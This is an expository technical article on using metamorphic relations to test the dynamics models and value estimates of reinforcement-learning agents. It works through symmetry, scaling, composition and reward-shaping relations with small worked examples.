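# Metamorphic relations as tests of the learned world models inside AI agents

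## What is a metamorphic relation, and why test a world model with one?

Metamorphic testing finds errors in software when nobody knows what the correct output is. The tester runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related in the way any correct program's would be. Software engineers devised the method in the 1990s for ordinary programs such as search routines and equation solvers. It also suits newer programs called *world models*, the learned parts of AI agents that predict the results of the agents' actions and often the rewards. An agent that plans with a world model acts on predictions about situations it has never been in, and for most of those situations there is no record of the correct outcome.

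### Checking one output against another

Suppose a program computes the sine of an angle to 100 digits. For the input 1.234, it prints a long decimal beginning 0.9438. A pocket calculator can confirm the first few digits, but not the last eighty. However, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the program should print the same number for π − 1.234. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester learns this without knowing the correct value.

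A *test oracle* is whatever tells a tester whether an output is correct. Chen and Tse (2021) call a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if the oracle takes too long to apply. This situation is called the *oracle problem*, and it is severe in machine learning. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) repeat an old remark by the computer scientists Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write a program of this kind if the right answer were already known. Of the 144 papers in their survey on testing machine learning, only one tested an agent that learns from rewards.

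A *metamorphic relation* is a statement, true of any correct system, of how outputs must relate to each other when the inputs relate to each other in a given way. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, which presents a tool for testing such agents, write it as an implication. For a program P and all inputs x and y,

r_in(x, y) ⟹ r_out(P(x), P(y)).

In the sine example, r_in is "y = π − x" and r_out is "P(x) = P(y)". Any program that breaks this relation is faulty, but some faulty programs satisfy it, such as one that prints zero for every angle.

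The output relation can be an inequality. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. In the survey's example, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million pages and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the engine passed. The tester can also choose later inputs based on earlier outputs. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that finds the shortest path from a to b in a network. The tester picks any node c on the returned path and runs the program again from a to c and from c to b. The two lengths must add up to the length of the original path.

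To run a test, the tester derives a relation from what the system is supposed to do and chooses some ordinary inputs, the *source cases*, which can be random. The tester then uses the relation to turn each source case into a *follow-up case*, runs the program on both, and compares the outputs. A pair of cases is a *violation* if its outputs break the relation by more than the *tolerance*, the largest departure that still counts as a pass. For the sine program, the tolerance only has to cover rounding error. A learned model is never exact, so its tester has to decide how much error to accept.

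The method goes back to a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), *Metamorphic Testing*. They thought it wasteful that testers discarded tests that had passed, and proposed building new tests from them. One of their examples is a faulty search routine that skips an element of a sorted list. When it searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly returns sixth place. The obvious next tests are to search for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40, and the routine finds neither. Another example is finding shortest paths, where checking an answer in a large network is impractical. They swapped the start and goal, which must leave the distance unchanged if every link runs both ways.

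Segura and colleagues note that testers of numerical programs had used identities in this way before 1998. The 1998 report extended the idea to relations of any kind. Its best-known success came later, with compilers, the programs that translate source code into something a machine can run. Deleting lines that a program never executes on a given input must not change what the compiled program does on that input. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues credits this one relation with finding over 100 faults in two of the most popular C compilers, GCC and LLVM. The definition has barely changed since, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one.

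### What a world model predicts

World models are used mostly in *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the environment is in some *state* s, the agent takes an *action* a, and it receives a *reward* r as the environment moves to the next state. Gross and colleagues use the example of a spacecraft learning to land. It receives its position, angle and rate of turn, and whether its legs touch the ground. It can fire the main engine, the left thruster or the right thruster, or do nothing, and it earns reward for landing in the target area. An agent chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*, usually written π. Often the agent gets only an observation, such as a camera image, which leaves out part of the state.

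A good policy collects a large sum of rewards over time. Most systems discount that sum, so that later rewards weigh less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1.

At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The *value* of a state is the sum the agent gets on average if it starts there and follows its policy. A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of that number.

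The *dynamics model* is the part of the world model that maps a state and an action to the next state. Feeding each output back in as the next input produces a *rollout*, an imagined sequence of events. Many world models use a *latent state*, an internal numerical code for the situation. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) describes two learned functions: an encoder that turns past observations and actions into a latent state, and a dynamics function that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In Dreamer, a widely used family of such agents, the model infers latent states from real observations during training and also learns to predict them without the current observation. According to *DreamTest* (2026), the model then produces rollouts from its predictions alone, so no observation corrects their errors.

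Agents use these predictions in two main ways. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes *decision-time* planning, in which the agent consults the model while choosing what to do next, from *background* planning, in which it uses the model to improve itself between encounters with the real environment. MuZero and PlaNet are decision-time planners. A planner of this kind runs the model forward under many candidate action sequences and picks the one with the best score. It can rarely afford to search to the end of the task, so it commonly stops after some number of steps H and lets a value estimate stand in for the rest:

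score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_(H−1) + γ^H V̂(ŝ_H).

Every term with a hat is a prediction, and an error in any of them can change which sequence the agent chooses. In background planning, the agent trains its policy on imagined rollouts and can then act without searching. Errors in the rollouts may persist in the policy.

The survey *World Models* (2026) treats both as optimization over imagined trajectories, and some agents combine them. In *Second Thoughts* (2026), a planner revises the choices of a learned policy, which also changes the experience the policy later learns from. A rule for when the planner intervenes raised average success on precision manipulation tasks to 53%, compared with 32% for planning without the rule.

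### Why the correct answers are missing

A planner compares possible actions, but the agent takes only one of them. If the lander fires its left thruster, the log records what happened next, but not what would have happened if it had fired the right. Longer rollouts leave even more outcomes unobserved. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are more than a million possible sequences, and the agent carries out only one.

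Covering the right states is also difficult, because training data come from whatever policy collected them. A planner searches for action sequences with high predicted scores, and may well find them in states the data never covered, including states where the model is too optimistic. The agent also reaches new states as its policy improves. True values are even harder to obtain, because a value depends on everything that happens afterwards and on the policy the agent follows. One completed episode gives one sample of a value, and the next round of training makes that sample out of date.

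A simulator removes part of the problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose three simple control tasks with known states and dynamics so they could compare predictions directly with the truth. But for a robot in a kitchen or a car in traffic, nobody can return to the same state and try a different action.

A metamorphic relation needs no rewinding. Suppose the lander is symmetrical, the ground is level and the air is still. Reflect the state left to right and swap the two thrusters, and the next state must come out reflected as well. With F̂ for the dynamics model and T for the reflection, the test is whether

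F̂(Ts, Ta) = T F̂(s, a).

The tester can check this relation in the model for any state and any action, tried or untried. A reflection leaves distances unchanged, so if the two sides lie a distance d apart, at least one of the two predictions is off by at least d/2. Both the check and the error bound assume that the relation is true of the real system, and a steady wind from the left would make it false. The inputs for which a relation holds are its *validity domain*, and a violation not caused by a model error is a *false alarm*.

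Developers already have two standard measures, and both leave gaps that such a test could fill. *Held-out prediction error* is the average distance between prediction and outcome on recorded data that the model did not train on. Because it needs recorded outcomes, it covers only the actions that the data-collecting policy took, and an average can hide a large error in the few states that a decision depends on. It is still useful, though. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) trained models of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and found that one-step error on held-out data tracked long-run accuracy better than how closely the models satisfied exact physical identities. Respecting a known law may therefore not be enough for a model to predict well.

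The other measure is *average return*, the total reward an agent collects per episode, averaged over a set of test episodes. It scores the whole agent, and an agent can earn high reward with an inaccurate dynamics model. It is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform in conditions outside the test set. For that reason, *Beyond Value*, by Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, tests the individual inferences of agents that search ahead.

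For robots, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) finds no widely accepted measure and warns that a model can predict futures that look plausible but get the effects of actions wrong. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) says that predictive accuracy is often a poor proxy for usefulness in control, a lesson it traces to earlier work on model-based reinforcement learning. This objection also applies to metamorphic tests, because they examine predictions.

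### Relations and single-output rules

A metamorphic relation compares at least two executions of a program on different inputs. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues distinguish it from a rule that a single output must obey, such as the rule that the sine of an angle lies between −1 and 1. If a program prints 1.3, the tester knows it is wrong without a second run. "Health never rises", for a video game without healing, is a rule of the same sort, because the tester can check it by comparing one prediction with the health that went in. To get a relation, the tester could start two otherwise identical predictions at 50 and 80 points of health and apply the same blow, one that kills neither character. If damage in this game does not depend on health, both characters must lose the same amount.

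The relation and the bound catch different mistakes. A sine program that doubles every output satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x) but breaks the bound wherever the true sine exceeds one half in size. A program that computes the cosine by mistake always stays within the bound but breaks the relation almost everywhere. Programmers have long written single-output rules like the bound into their code as *assertions*. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) cites comparisons in which metamorphic relations consistently found more faults than assertions, though they sometimes took more work. Metamorphic testing also differs from differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same input, and from checking whether several dynamics models agree about one state.

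Researchers do not always keep to these boundaries. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael check simulators against identities such as cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, which can be tested on a single state, yet they describe their check as structurally the same as metamorphic testing. Studies of agents and video models also mix single-state checks with metamorphic relations. If a study reports only the combined number of failures, readers cannot tell how many the relations found.

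### Measuring a test with inserted faults

If a set of relations finds no violations, the model may be good or the test may be weak. Testers check the test by inserting faults into the system. A *mutant* is a copy of the system with one inserted fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and the share of mutants that a test exposes measures its power. The doubled sine is a mutant that the reflection relation misses. Liu and colleagues made 4,733 mutants of five Java programs and used the unaltered programs as the oracle for correct outputs. They scored a set of relations by (m − c)/(o − c), where m is the number of mutants that the relations exposed, o is the number that the oracle exposed, and c is the number that crashed. A score of 0 means that the relations exposed no more mutants than crashes did, and a score of 1 means that they exposed as many as the oracle. Swapped signs may not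 resemble the faults that learning agents have in practice, so Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) based the mutants in *muPRL* on real faults they collected from reinforcement-learning projects.

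## Which relations should a correct dynamics model satisfy?

A tester can know that a table is level and smooth without being able to compute how a puck will slide across it. Relations for a dynamics model come from facts like these. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (Hiremath, Claus and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form as f(g(X)) = h(f(X)), which means that changing the model's input by g must change its output by h.

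Every relation has a precondition, the fact about the environment that makes it true. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, test *surrogates*, learned models that replace expensive simulations. They accept a candidate relation only if it has a basis in the physics or the software, the case meets its preconditions, the boundary conditions and outputs still correspond after the transformation, and the tolerance exceeds the measurement error. They also warn that a relation can hold in the physics but fail in the program. For example, flow past a cylinder may be symmetric about the centre line of a channel even though the mesh of points used to compute it is not.

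No complete list of relations exists. *NOETHER* (2026) derives families of relations from the mathematical operations a program performs, but its division of those operations into eight types is a hypothesis, based partly on an earlier catalogue of 84 relations. The families below are the most useful for an agent's dynamics model.

### Symmetry

Write F for the true dynamics, F̂ for the learned model and g for a transformation such as the lander's reflection. The dynamics are symmetric under g if transforming the state and action before a step gives the same result as transforming the outcome afterwards:

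F(gs, ga) = g F(s, a).

This is true if everything that affects the next state either changes along with g or stays the same under g. A left-right reflection doesn't change gravity, which still points down. The steady wind that broke the lander's relation no longer breaks it if the tester adds the wind to the state and reflects it too. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) traces this notion of symmetry to Ravindran's 2004 work on decision processes.

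The tester has to know what g does to each number in the state, because one wrong sign is enough to make a perfect model fail the test. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules for reflections. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, a reflection reverses the sign of the pole's angle, its angular velocity, the cart's velocity and the force on the cart. In three dimensions, angular velocities follow a different rule from linear velocities. A left-right reflection leaves the spin of a wheel rolling straight ahead unchanged but turns a robot's left turn into a right turn. For a walking robot, the tester must also swap the readings of the left and right limbs.

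If the outcome of an action is partly random, the relation concerns probabilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(gs′ | gs, ga).

The chance of reaching s′ from s must equal the chance of reaching the mirror image of s′ from the mirror image of s. Two single samples can therefore disagree even if the model is correct, so the tester has to compare distributions or averages over many samples. This matters for video-generating models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Group Actions*, ran such models five times from the same frame with the same actions, and the camera paths in the generated videos diverged.

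Symmetric dynamics can produce asymmetric data because, as *MIRROR* (2026) notes, whether recorded transitions look symmetric also depends on how they were collected. If a robot's operators mostly turned left, the log will be lopsided even if the robot's dynamics are symmetric. A tester therefore cannot tell from the data whether the dynamics are symmetric. A lopsided log is also a good reason to run the test, since a model trained on it may learn left turns better than right ones.

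*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proves two results that reduce the number of checks a tester needs. If the relation holds exactly for one step, it holds for rollouts of any length, provided that the tester transforms every action in the sequence. If it holds for each of several transformations, it also holds for their combinations, so six checks can cover the 64 combinations of six mirror-like transformations. Both proofs assume exact agreement on every input, but a test samples inputs and allows a tolerance. If the test allows a discrepancy of ε for each transformation, the discrepancy for a combination of m of them may reach mε after a single step. In a chaotic system, small discrepancies also grow exponentially along the rollout.

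### From a violation to an error

Let e(s, a) = F̂(s, a) − F(s, a) be the model's error. Reflections, rotations and relabellings are linear, so g F̂(s, a) = g F(s, a) + g e(s, a). The discrepancy between the two predictions is then

F̂(gs, ga) − g F̂(s, a) = F(gs, ga) + e(gs, ga) − g F(s, a) − g e(s, a).

Because the true dynamics are symmetric, the two terms in F cancel, which leaves

F̂(gs, ga) − g F̂(s, a) = e(gs, ga) − g e(s, a).

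The tester can compute the left side without knowing any correct answer, and the right side contains only errors. If g preserves distances, g e(s, a) has the same length as e(s, a). A discrepancy of size d is then at most the sum of the two errors' sizes, so at least one error is d/2 or larger. The lander example used this bound. The tester cannot tell from the discrepancy alone which of the two predictions is worse.

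If g stretches distances by a factor of up to k, the same argument gives d ≤ |e(gs, ga)| + k|e(s, a)|, and at least one error is d/(1 + k) or more. A state may also mix metres with radians, so the tester has to decide how much each counts towards the distance. If g swaps a robot's left and right legs, both legs must get the same weight, or g will not preserve the distance.

There is no bound in the other direction. If the error in the mirrored case is the mirror image of the error in the original case, the right side is zero however large the errors are.

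A puck on a frictionless table shows both outcomes. Its state is its velocity v along a line, and the action is a push that changes the velocity by u, so the true dynamics are v′ = v + u. Of two faulty models, the biased model predicts v + u + 0.1 and the damped model predicts 0.9(v + u).

The mirror test reverses the signs of v and u and checks that only the sign of the prediction changes. For v = 1 and u = 0.5, the correct answer is 1.5. The biased model predicts 1.6 for this case and −1.4 for its mirror image, where symmetry requires −1.6. It fails by 0.2, which is twice its error of 0.1. The damped model predicts 1.35 and −1.35, so it passes even though both predictions are off by 0.15.

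Another relation reveals the damped model's error. On a frictionless table, adding a constant c to the starting velocity must add c to the next velocity. The damped model's output shifts by only 0.9c, which is 0.1c too little. With c = 2, it predicts 3.15 where the relation requires 3.35. The biased model passes this test because its output shifts by exactly c. Adding a constant does not reverse the error, so the error identity gives a discrepancy of e(v + c, u) − e(v, u), in which a constant bias cancels.

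The size of c also matters, because with a tolerance of 0.05 the tester catches the damped model only if c is above 0.5. But if drag on the table removes a tenth of the puck's speed at every step, 0.9(v + u) is the correct model, and flagging it for violating the relation is a false alarm.

### More relations for a single step

**Relabelling identical objects.** Suppose a state lists the positions and velocities of two identical balls. If the tester swaps the balls in the list, the model's predictions for them must swap too. This is a symmetry in which g is a permutation, so the half-discrepancy bound applies. The balls must match in mass, size and everything else that affects their motion, and if an action refers to a ball by number, the tester must update that number. Lam and colleagues apply a similar rule to a strategy game in which two armies fight along a top and a bottom lane. Swapping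 the lanes, along with any purchases made for them, must swap the predicted outcomes. Li and colleagues renumber the nodes of a mesh, and the surrogate they test passes to within rounding error. Some architectures have such a symmetry built in, so the test is uninformative for them.

**Irrelevant features.** Repainting a puck should not change where it goes. If a state consists of x, which affects the motion, and c, which does not, the model must predict the same next x whatever the value of c. This relation may not hold if the model sees only part of the state. For example, if red pucks are heavier and the model cannot observe mass, a correct predictor would use colour to infer it. The tester must therefore know that the feature neither affects the motion nor reveals anything hidden that does.

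**Monotone response** means that a harder push to the right must not lead to a lower velocity to the right. Although this relation is an inequality, a violation still gives a bound on the model's error. If the model predicts that the harder push gives the puck a velocity to the right that is lower by m, its two errors differ by at least m, so at least one of them is m/2 or more in size. The relation must hold over the whole range the tester uses, and it often fails over longer horizons because a puck that got a harder push may have hit a wall and be moving the other way.

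**Scaling.** If v and u both double, the puck's next velocity must double. The biased model fails this test by 0.1 and the damped model passes. Doubling also doubles any error in the first prediction, so the guaranteed error is a third of the discrepancy instead of half. Some scaling relations leave the output unchanged. In an example from Hiremath and colleagues, two physical constants affect the speed of ocean currents only through their ratio, so multiplying both by the same number must not change the currents. The Reynolds number, which combines speed, size and viscosity, gives a similar relation for fluid flow. Flows of the same shape with the same Reynolds number have the same pattern after rescaling, but Li and colleagues note that this holds only within one physical regime. It doesn't cover flows fast enough to compress the fluid, for example.

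### Relations across several steps

Some models take the length of the time step as an input. For these, one long step must agree with several short ones. If Φ_t is the true change over a time t, then

Φ_(s+t) = Φ_t ∘ Φ_s,

which means that advancing by s and then by t is the same as advancing by s + t. Shikhman (2026), in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, gives two preconditions. The dynamics must not depend on the time of day, so to speak, and the state must contain everything that determines the future. For an agent there is one more, that the action stays the same throughout the interval.

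Here too, the discrepancy can be split into separate errors. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) writes it as the error of the long step minus the accumulated error of the short ones, so at least one of these errors is half the discrepancy or more. The paper also shows that if a model cannot represent the true rate of change, the largest parts of the two errors cancel when steps are short, and the discrepancy shrinks much faster than the error does. The test then checks, at best, whether the model is consistent with itself. For example, a model that wrongly slows the puck according to v(t) = v₀e^(−kt) passes for every pair of step lengths.

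Shikhman tried the relation on learned models of heat flow and of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion. Trajectories with larger discrepancies tended to have larger errors in long rollouts, with a rank correlation of 0.635 across all the test trajectories, which covered different equations and architectures. For Burgers' equation alone, with no change in the test conditions, the correlation was 0.414 for one type of network and 0.158 for another. Much of the overall correlation may therefore reflect differences between the models and equations, and the relation looks less useful for picking out a single model's bad predictions.

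A conventional solver can help set the tolerance. *Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps* (2026) compares one full step with two half steps in a learned model of a paracetamol molecule. A standard numerical method does not give exactly the same result both ways either, so the paper uses that method's discrepancy as a baseline. The learned model's discrepancy matched the baseline for steps of up to about 4 femtoseconds.

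Most agents' world models have a fixed time step, but some can vary it. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the rate of change of its latent state, then multiplies that rate by the step length to estimate the change in state. This is an approximation because the rate can change during the step. One long step can therefore differ from two short ones even if the learned rate is exact, and the test's tolerance has to allow for this difference.

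If a robot moves forward a metre and then back a metre, it should end up where it started. Wang and colleagues write this as F(F(s, a), a⁻¹) = s, where a⁻¹ undoes a. They also require that two action sequences with the same overall motion lead to the same place. Their third condition, that doing nothing leaves the state unchanged, is a single-output rule because it concerns only one prediction. In practice, video models violate all three conditions.

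These relations assume that actions are reversible displacements and that nothing else in the scene moves. A robot that pushes a cup forward does not bring it back by reversing, and a robot that drives into a wall and then reverses may end up behind its starting point. Because the puck has momentum, it keeps moving between a push and the opposite push. The second push restores its velocity but not its position, so the tester can compare only the velocity.

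Turning also complicates matters, because the result of a turn and a move depends on their order. If a robot moves a metre forward and then turns left by 90 degrees, it finishes 1.41 metres from where it would be if it had turned first. Reversing the signs of an action doesn't always undo it, either. Suppose a single action moves the robot forward by a metre and turns it by 10 degrees. The action with the signs reversed moves it back along its new heading, so even a perfect model predicts that it will end up about 17 centimetres from the start. Wang and colleagues use sign reversal and sums of small motions as approximations, and they compare equivalent sequences only over windows of two, four or six steps.

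The table shows how the two faulty puck models score on five relations, again with v = 1 and u = 0.5. An exact model would score zero on all five.

| Relation | Biased model, v + u + 0.1 | Damped model, 0.9(v + u) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing v and u reverses the output | 0.2 | 0 |
| Adding 2 to v adds 2 to the output | 0 | 0.2 |
| Doubling v and u doubles the output | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pushing by 0.5, then by −0.5, restores v | 0.2 | 0.235 |
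| Pushing by 0.5, then by 0, equals the reverse order | 0 | 0.045 |

Only the test with cancelling pushes reveals errors in both models, because the errors of its two steps add up. In the other tests, the error in one case can offset the error in the other.

Relations of this kind also determine the outcomes of unrecorded transitions. If going north and then east always leads to the same place as going east and then north, three recorded moves around a square are enough to infer the fourth. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) tested whether models make this inference, both in simulated homes and in worlds where actions commute or have inverses. The goals were at most four actions away, and every shortest path to them included a transition left out of training. Models trained to predict the next state reached at most 29% of the goals by a shortest path, compared with 48% to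 99% for models designed to respect the composition of actions. Ordinary training on single steps evidently does little to make models satisfy these relations.

If two histories lead to the same state, the same actions must have the same consequences from then on. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test for models that predict sequences of moves. The test samples two sequences that reach the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its moves a probability above a threshold, such as 1%.

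Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full to explain why looking one move ahead is not enough. A model that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move whenever no column is full. With 1,000 rows, no column is full in over 99% of states. The model also passes the test on histories that lead to the same state, because it allows the same continuations after every history. They therefore also require that histories leading to different states differ in at least one allowed continuation, and the random model fails this test completely.

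To apply the relation, the tester must know the environment's rules well enough to tell when two histories reach the same state. The histories must also give the model the same information about that state. Suppose an agent can reach a room by two routes and looks behind a door on only one of them. Both routes end in the same state, but a correct model should predict what is behind the door more confidently after the route on which the agent looked.

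### Testing a model that works in latent states

All these relations transform a state, and many world models have no readable state to transform. We know how the transformation g changes a camera image or a steering command, but usually not how it changes the latent code. Lam and colleagues restrict their method to agents whose states people can interpret, which excludes MuZero.

A tester can compare latent codes directly if the world model is built so that a known operation on the code corresponds to a transformation of the scene. *SWAP* (2026), a world model for a robot that runs obstacle courses, is built this way for reflections. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) makes the comparison by encoding a transformed observation, applying the corresponding operation to the original observation's code, and measuring the distance between the two results.

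For other models, the tester can apply g outside the model and compare what comes out. For a reflection, the test has these steps:

1. Take a recorded history of observations and actions, and choose the actions to imagine next.
2. Reflect every observation and every action, past and future.
3. Encode the original history and the reflected one separately, and roll each forward under its own actions.
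4. Decode both results into images, reflect the one from the original history, and compare the two.

The tester must transform the whole history, because the latent state depends on all of it. As Schmidt and colleagues point out, a single frame does not reveal velocity, so their encoder takes three. If the tester reflected only the last frame, a ball moving along the left side of the screen would appear to jump to the right, and the model would be predicting from an impossible past. Camera placement also matters, which is why *MIRROR* defines symmetry in terms of observations. If a camera sits to one side of the robot, reflecting its image does not produce the view it would have of the reflected scene.

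Comparing latent codes directly is risky even for relations in which the code should not need transforming, such as when two histories end in the same state. Under Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition of a faithful world model, equal codes must imply equal states, but equal states need not have equal codes, so two codes can differ without affecting the predictions. Wang and colleagues use distances between codes to train their models, because decoding at every training step would take too much computation, but they evaluate the results on camera positions recovered from the generated frames.

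Decoding adds an error of its own. Let r be the decoder's error on the original case, meaning the distance between a real frame and its reconstruction, and let p be the further error that encoding and prediction cause in the decoded frame. Let r′ and p′ be the same quantities for the reflected case. By the argument used earlier, the discrepancy d is at most p + p′ + r + r′, so at least one of p and p′ is

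(d − r − r′)/2 or more.

If two decoded frames differ by 0.10 and the decoder alone is off by 0.03 on each, the guaranteed prediction error falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Imagined actions have no real frame to reconstruct, so the tester has to estimate the decoder's error, r, from recorded frames. A pose estimator, such as the program Wang and colleagues use to recover camera positions from video, adds error in the same way.

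A decoder can also hide a violation. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes a model trained on a triangle whose rotation the agent could not control. The latent state left out the rotation, and the decoder drew a blur averaged over all orientations. That blur looks much the same when reflected, so the model could pass a reflection test without predicting the orientation.

To locate the fault, the tester can repeat the comparison without a rollout. If the reflected and original histories already disagree after encoding and decoding, the fault may lie partly or wholly in the encoder or decoder. The encoder can also cause errors that appear only later in a rollout. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to an encoder and kept the dynamics exact, the physical state was still easy to read from the codes, but the predicted codes became badly wrong over 30 steps.

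If an agent has no image decoder, testers can compare its predicted rewards or value estimates instead. When the task has the same symmetry as the dynamics, a reflection must leave both unchanged. But each is a single number, so very different futures can have the same reward or value. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, nearly every predicted reward is zero, and a model can match on all of them while putting every piece in the wrong place. The parts of the agent that predict rewards and values can also make up for poor dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these parts, and the policy, from an agent called TD-MPC2, then planned with the remaining dynamics model alone. On two of the three tasks, the versions that had learned from images lost most of their reward.

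## Which relations should a correct value estimate satisfy?

A state's value depends on how the agent will behave as well as on the environment. The *optimal value* of a state, V*(s), is the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect from s. The value of one policy π, V^π(s), can be much lower. Some relations hold for both, and others only for V*, so a tester has to know which of the two an agent estimates. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, worked with agents of both kinds, including Muesli, which learns the value of its current policy, and VPN, which learns the optimal value.

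A corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, shows the difference. The agent moves one cell left or right at each step. It earns a reward of 1 on entering cell 0 or cell 6, and the episode ends there. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are

V*(1) = V*(5) = 1, V*(2) = V*(4) = 0.9 and V*(3) = 0.81.

Under a policy that always moves right, the value of cell 4 is still 0.9, but the value of cell 2 is only 0.729, because the agent walks past the middle to the far end. Both values given for cell 2 are correct, but they are for different policies.

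### Mirrored states

Suppose a transformation g preserves the dynamics, as in the last section, and also the rewards, so that R(gs, ga) = R(s, a). These are the two conditions by which van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, define a task with symmetries. Every policy π then has a mirrored policy, which does in gs the mirror image of what π does in s. Any sequence of events that can follow from s under π has a mirror image that can follow from gs under the mirrored policy, with the same probability and the same rewards. The two values are therefore equal. Since this is true of every policy, including the best one,

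V*(gs) = V*(s).

For the agent's own policy π, V^π(gs) = V^π(s) holds if π is mirror-symmetric, meaning that it picks ga in gs as often as it picks a in s. The policy that always moves right isn't symmetric, so its correct values for cells 2 and 4, 0.729 and 0.9, fail the mirror test. The failure comes from the policy's asymmetry and is a false alarm about the value estimate. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) cites a proof that the equality holds, even for poor policies, if the policy was designed on a reduced version of the task in which mirrored states count as one.

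The condition on rewards is easy to overlook. If the right end of the corridor gives a reward of 2, the dynamics are still symmetric, but V*(4) becomes 1.8 and V*(2) becomes 1.458. A tester can often restore the relation by reflecting the rewards too, provided the agent takes its goal as an input.

Relabelling gives relations of the same kind. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks on networks of nodes, where two states can be identical except for how the nodes are numbered. Ordinary methods that keep a table of values treat such states as unrelated, so they can learn a good value for one and nothing about the other.

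The half-discrepancy bound from the last section also applies to values. Suppose an agent estimates the optimal values of cells 2 and 4, which should be equal, as 0.85 and 0.60. The discrepancy is 0.25, so at least one estimate must be off by at least 0.125. The actual errors are 0.05 and 0.30.

### Changing the rewards

If a tester multiplies every reward by α and adds β at every step, the discounted sum changes in a predictable way. The added part contributes β + γβ + γ²β + …, which comes to β/(1 − γ), so

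V′(s) = αV(s) + β/(1 − γ).

This relation holds for any fixed policy. It also holds for V* if α is positive, because the change then preserves the ranking of policies. If α is negative, the best policy becomes the worst, and the relation fails for V*.

It also fails if episodes can end, because the agent stops collecting β when they do. If we add 1 to every reward in the corridor, an agent that walks from cell 2 to the nearest end collects 1 and then 2, worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while the formula gives 0.9 + 10 = 10.9. Walking to the end is also no longer the best policy, because an agent that paces forever between two inner cells collects 1 at every step, which is worth 10. The correct optimal value is therefore 10 for every inner cell. Multiplying every reward by a positive α, without adding β, still multiplies the optimal values by α.

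Another change works even when episodes end. It adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where φ is any function of the state that is zero wherever an episode can end. The agent loses on leaving each state what it gained on entering it, so only the starting state's −φ(s) remains, and the new value is V(s) − φ(s). *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (Valieva and Banerjee, 2024) uses this kind of change to give agents more frequent rewards. In the corridor, if φ is 0.5 in cell 3 and zero elsewhere, the value of cell 3 must fall from 0.81 to 0.31, and no other value may change.

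The factor γ is essential here. *MDPMORPH* gives a reward formula for LunarLander, the spacecraft task from the first section, that includes the change in a score for position, speed and tilt, but without the γ. Without it, these terms do not cancel exactly in a discounted sum.

Whether a relation holds can also depend on the signs of the rewards. One of the nine relations in *MDPMORPH* requires an agent to accumulate more reward, by at least some threshold, over a longer run than over a shorter one from the same start. That is reasonable in CartPole, which gives a reward of 1 for every step. In LunarLander, firing the engines reduces the reward, so a good agent can have a lower total after 60 steps than after 50.

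Most value networks do not take the reward function as an input, so a reward-change test requires the tester to recompute the values, either by planning in the world model with the new rewards or by retraining the agent. Two training runs rarely give identical values even with identical rewards, so a test that uses retraining needs a tolerance that covers this variation.

### Easier states

Suppose that whatever an agent can achieve from s, it can also achieve from s′. For example, s′ may be the same situation with an obstacle removed. For every policy from s there is then a policy from s′ that expects at least as much reward. Applying this to the best policy from s gives

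V*(s′) ≥ V*(s).

As with a monotone response, if two estimates are in the wrong order by m, at least one of them is off by at least m/2. The relation doesn't determine how much higher V*(s′) should be, so an agent that assigns the same value to every state passes.

Opening a third exit, also worth 1, beside cell 3 raises that cell's optimal value from 0.81 to 1 and lowers no other value. Other changes that look helpful may lower some values. For example, a lander with more fuel is heavier, so it may be unable to stop in time where a lighter one could. A penalty for leftover fuel in the agent's reward could also lower the value.

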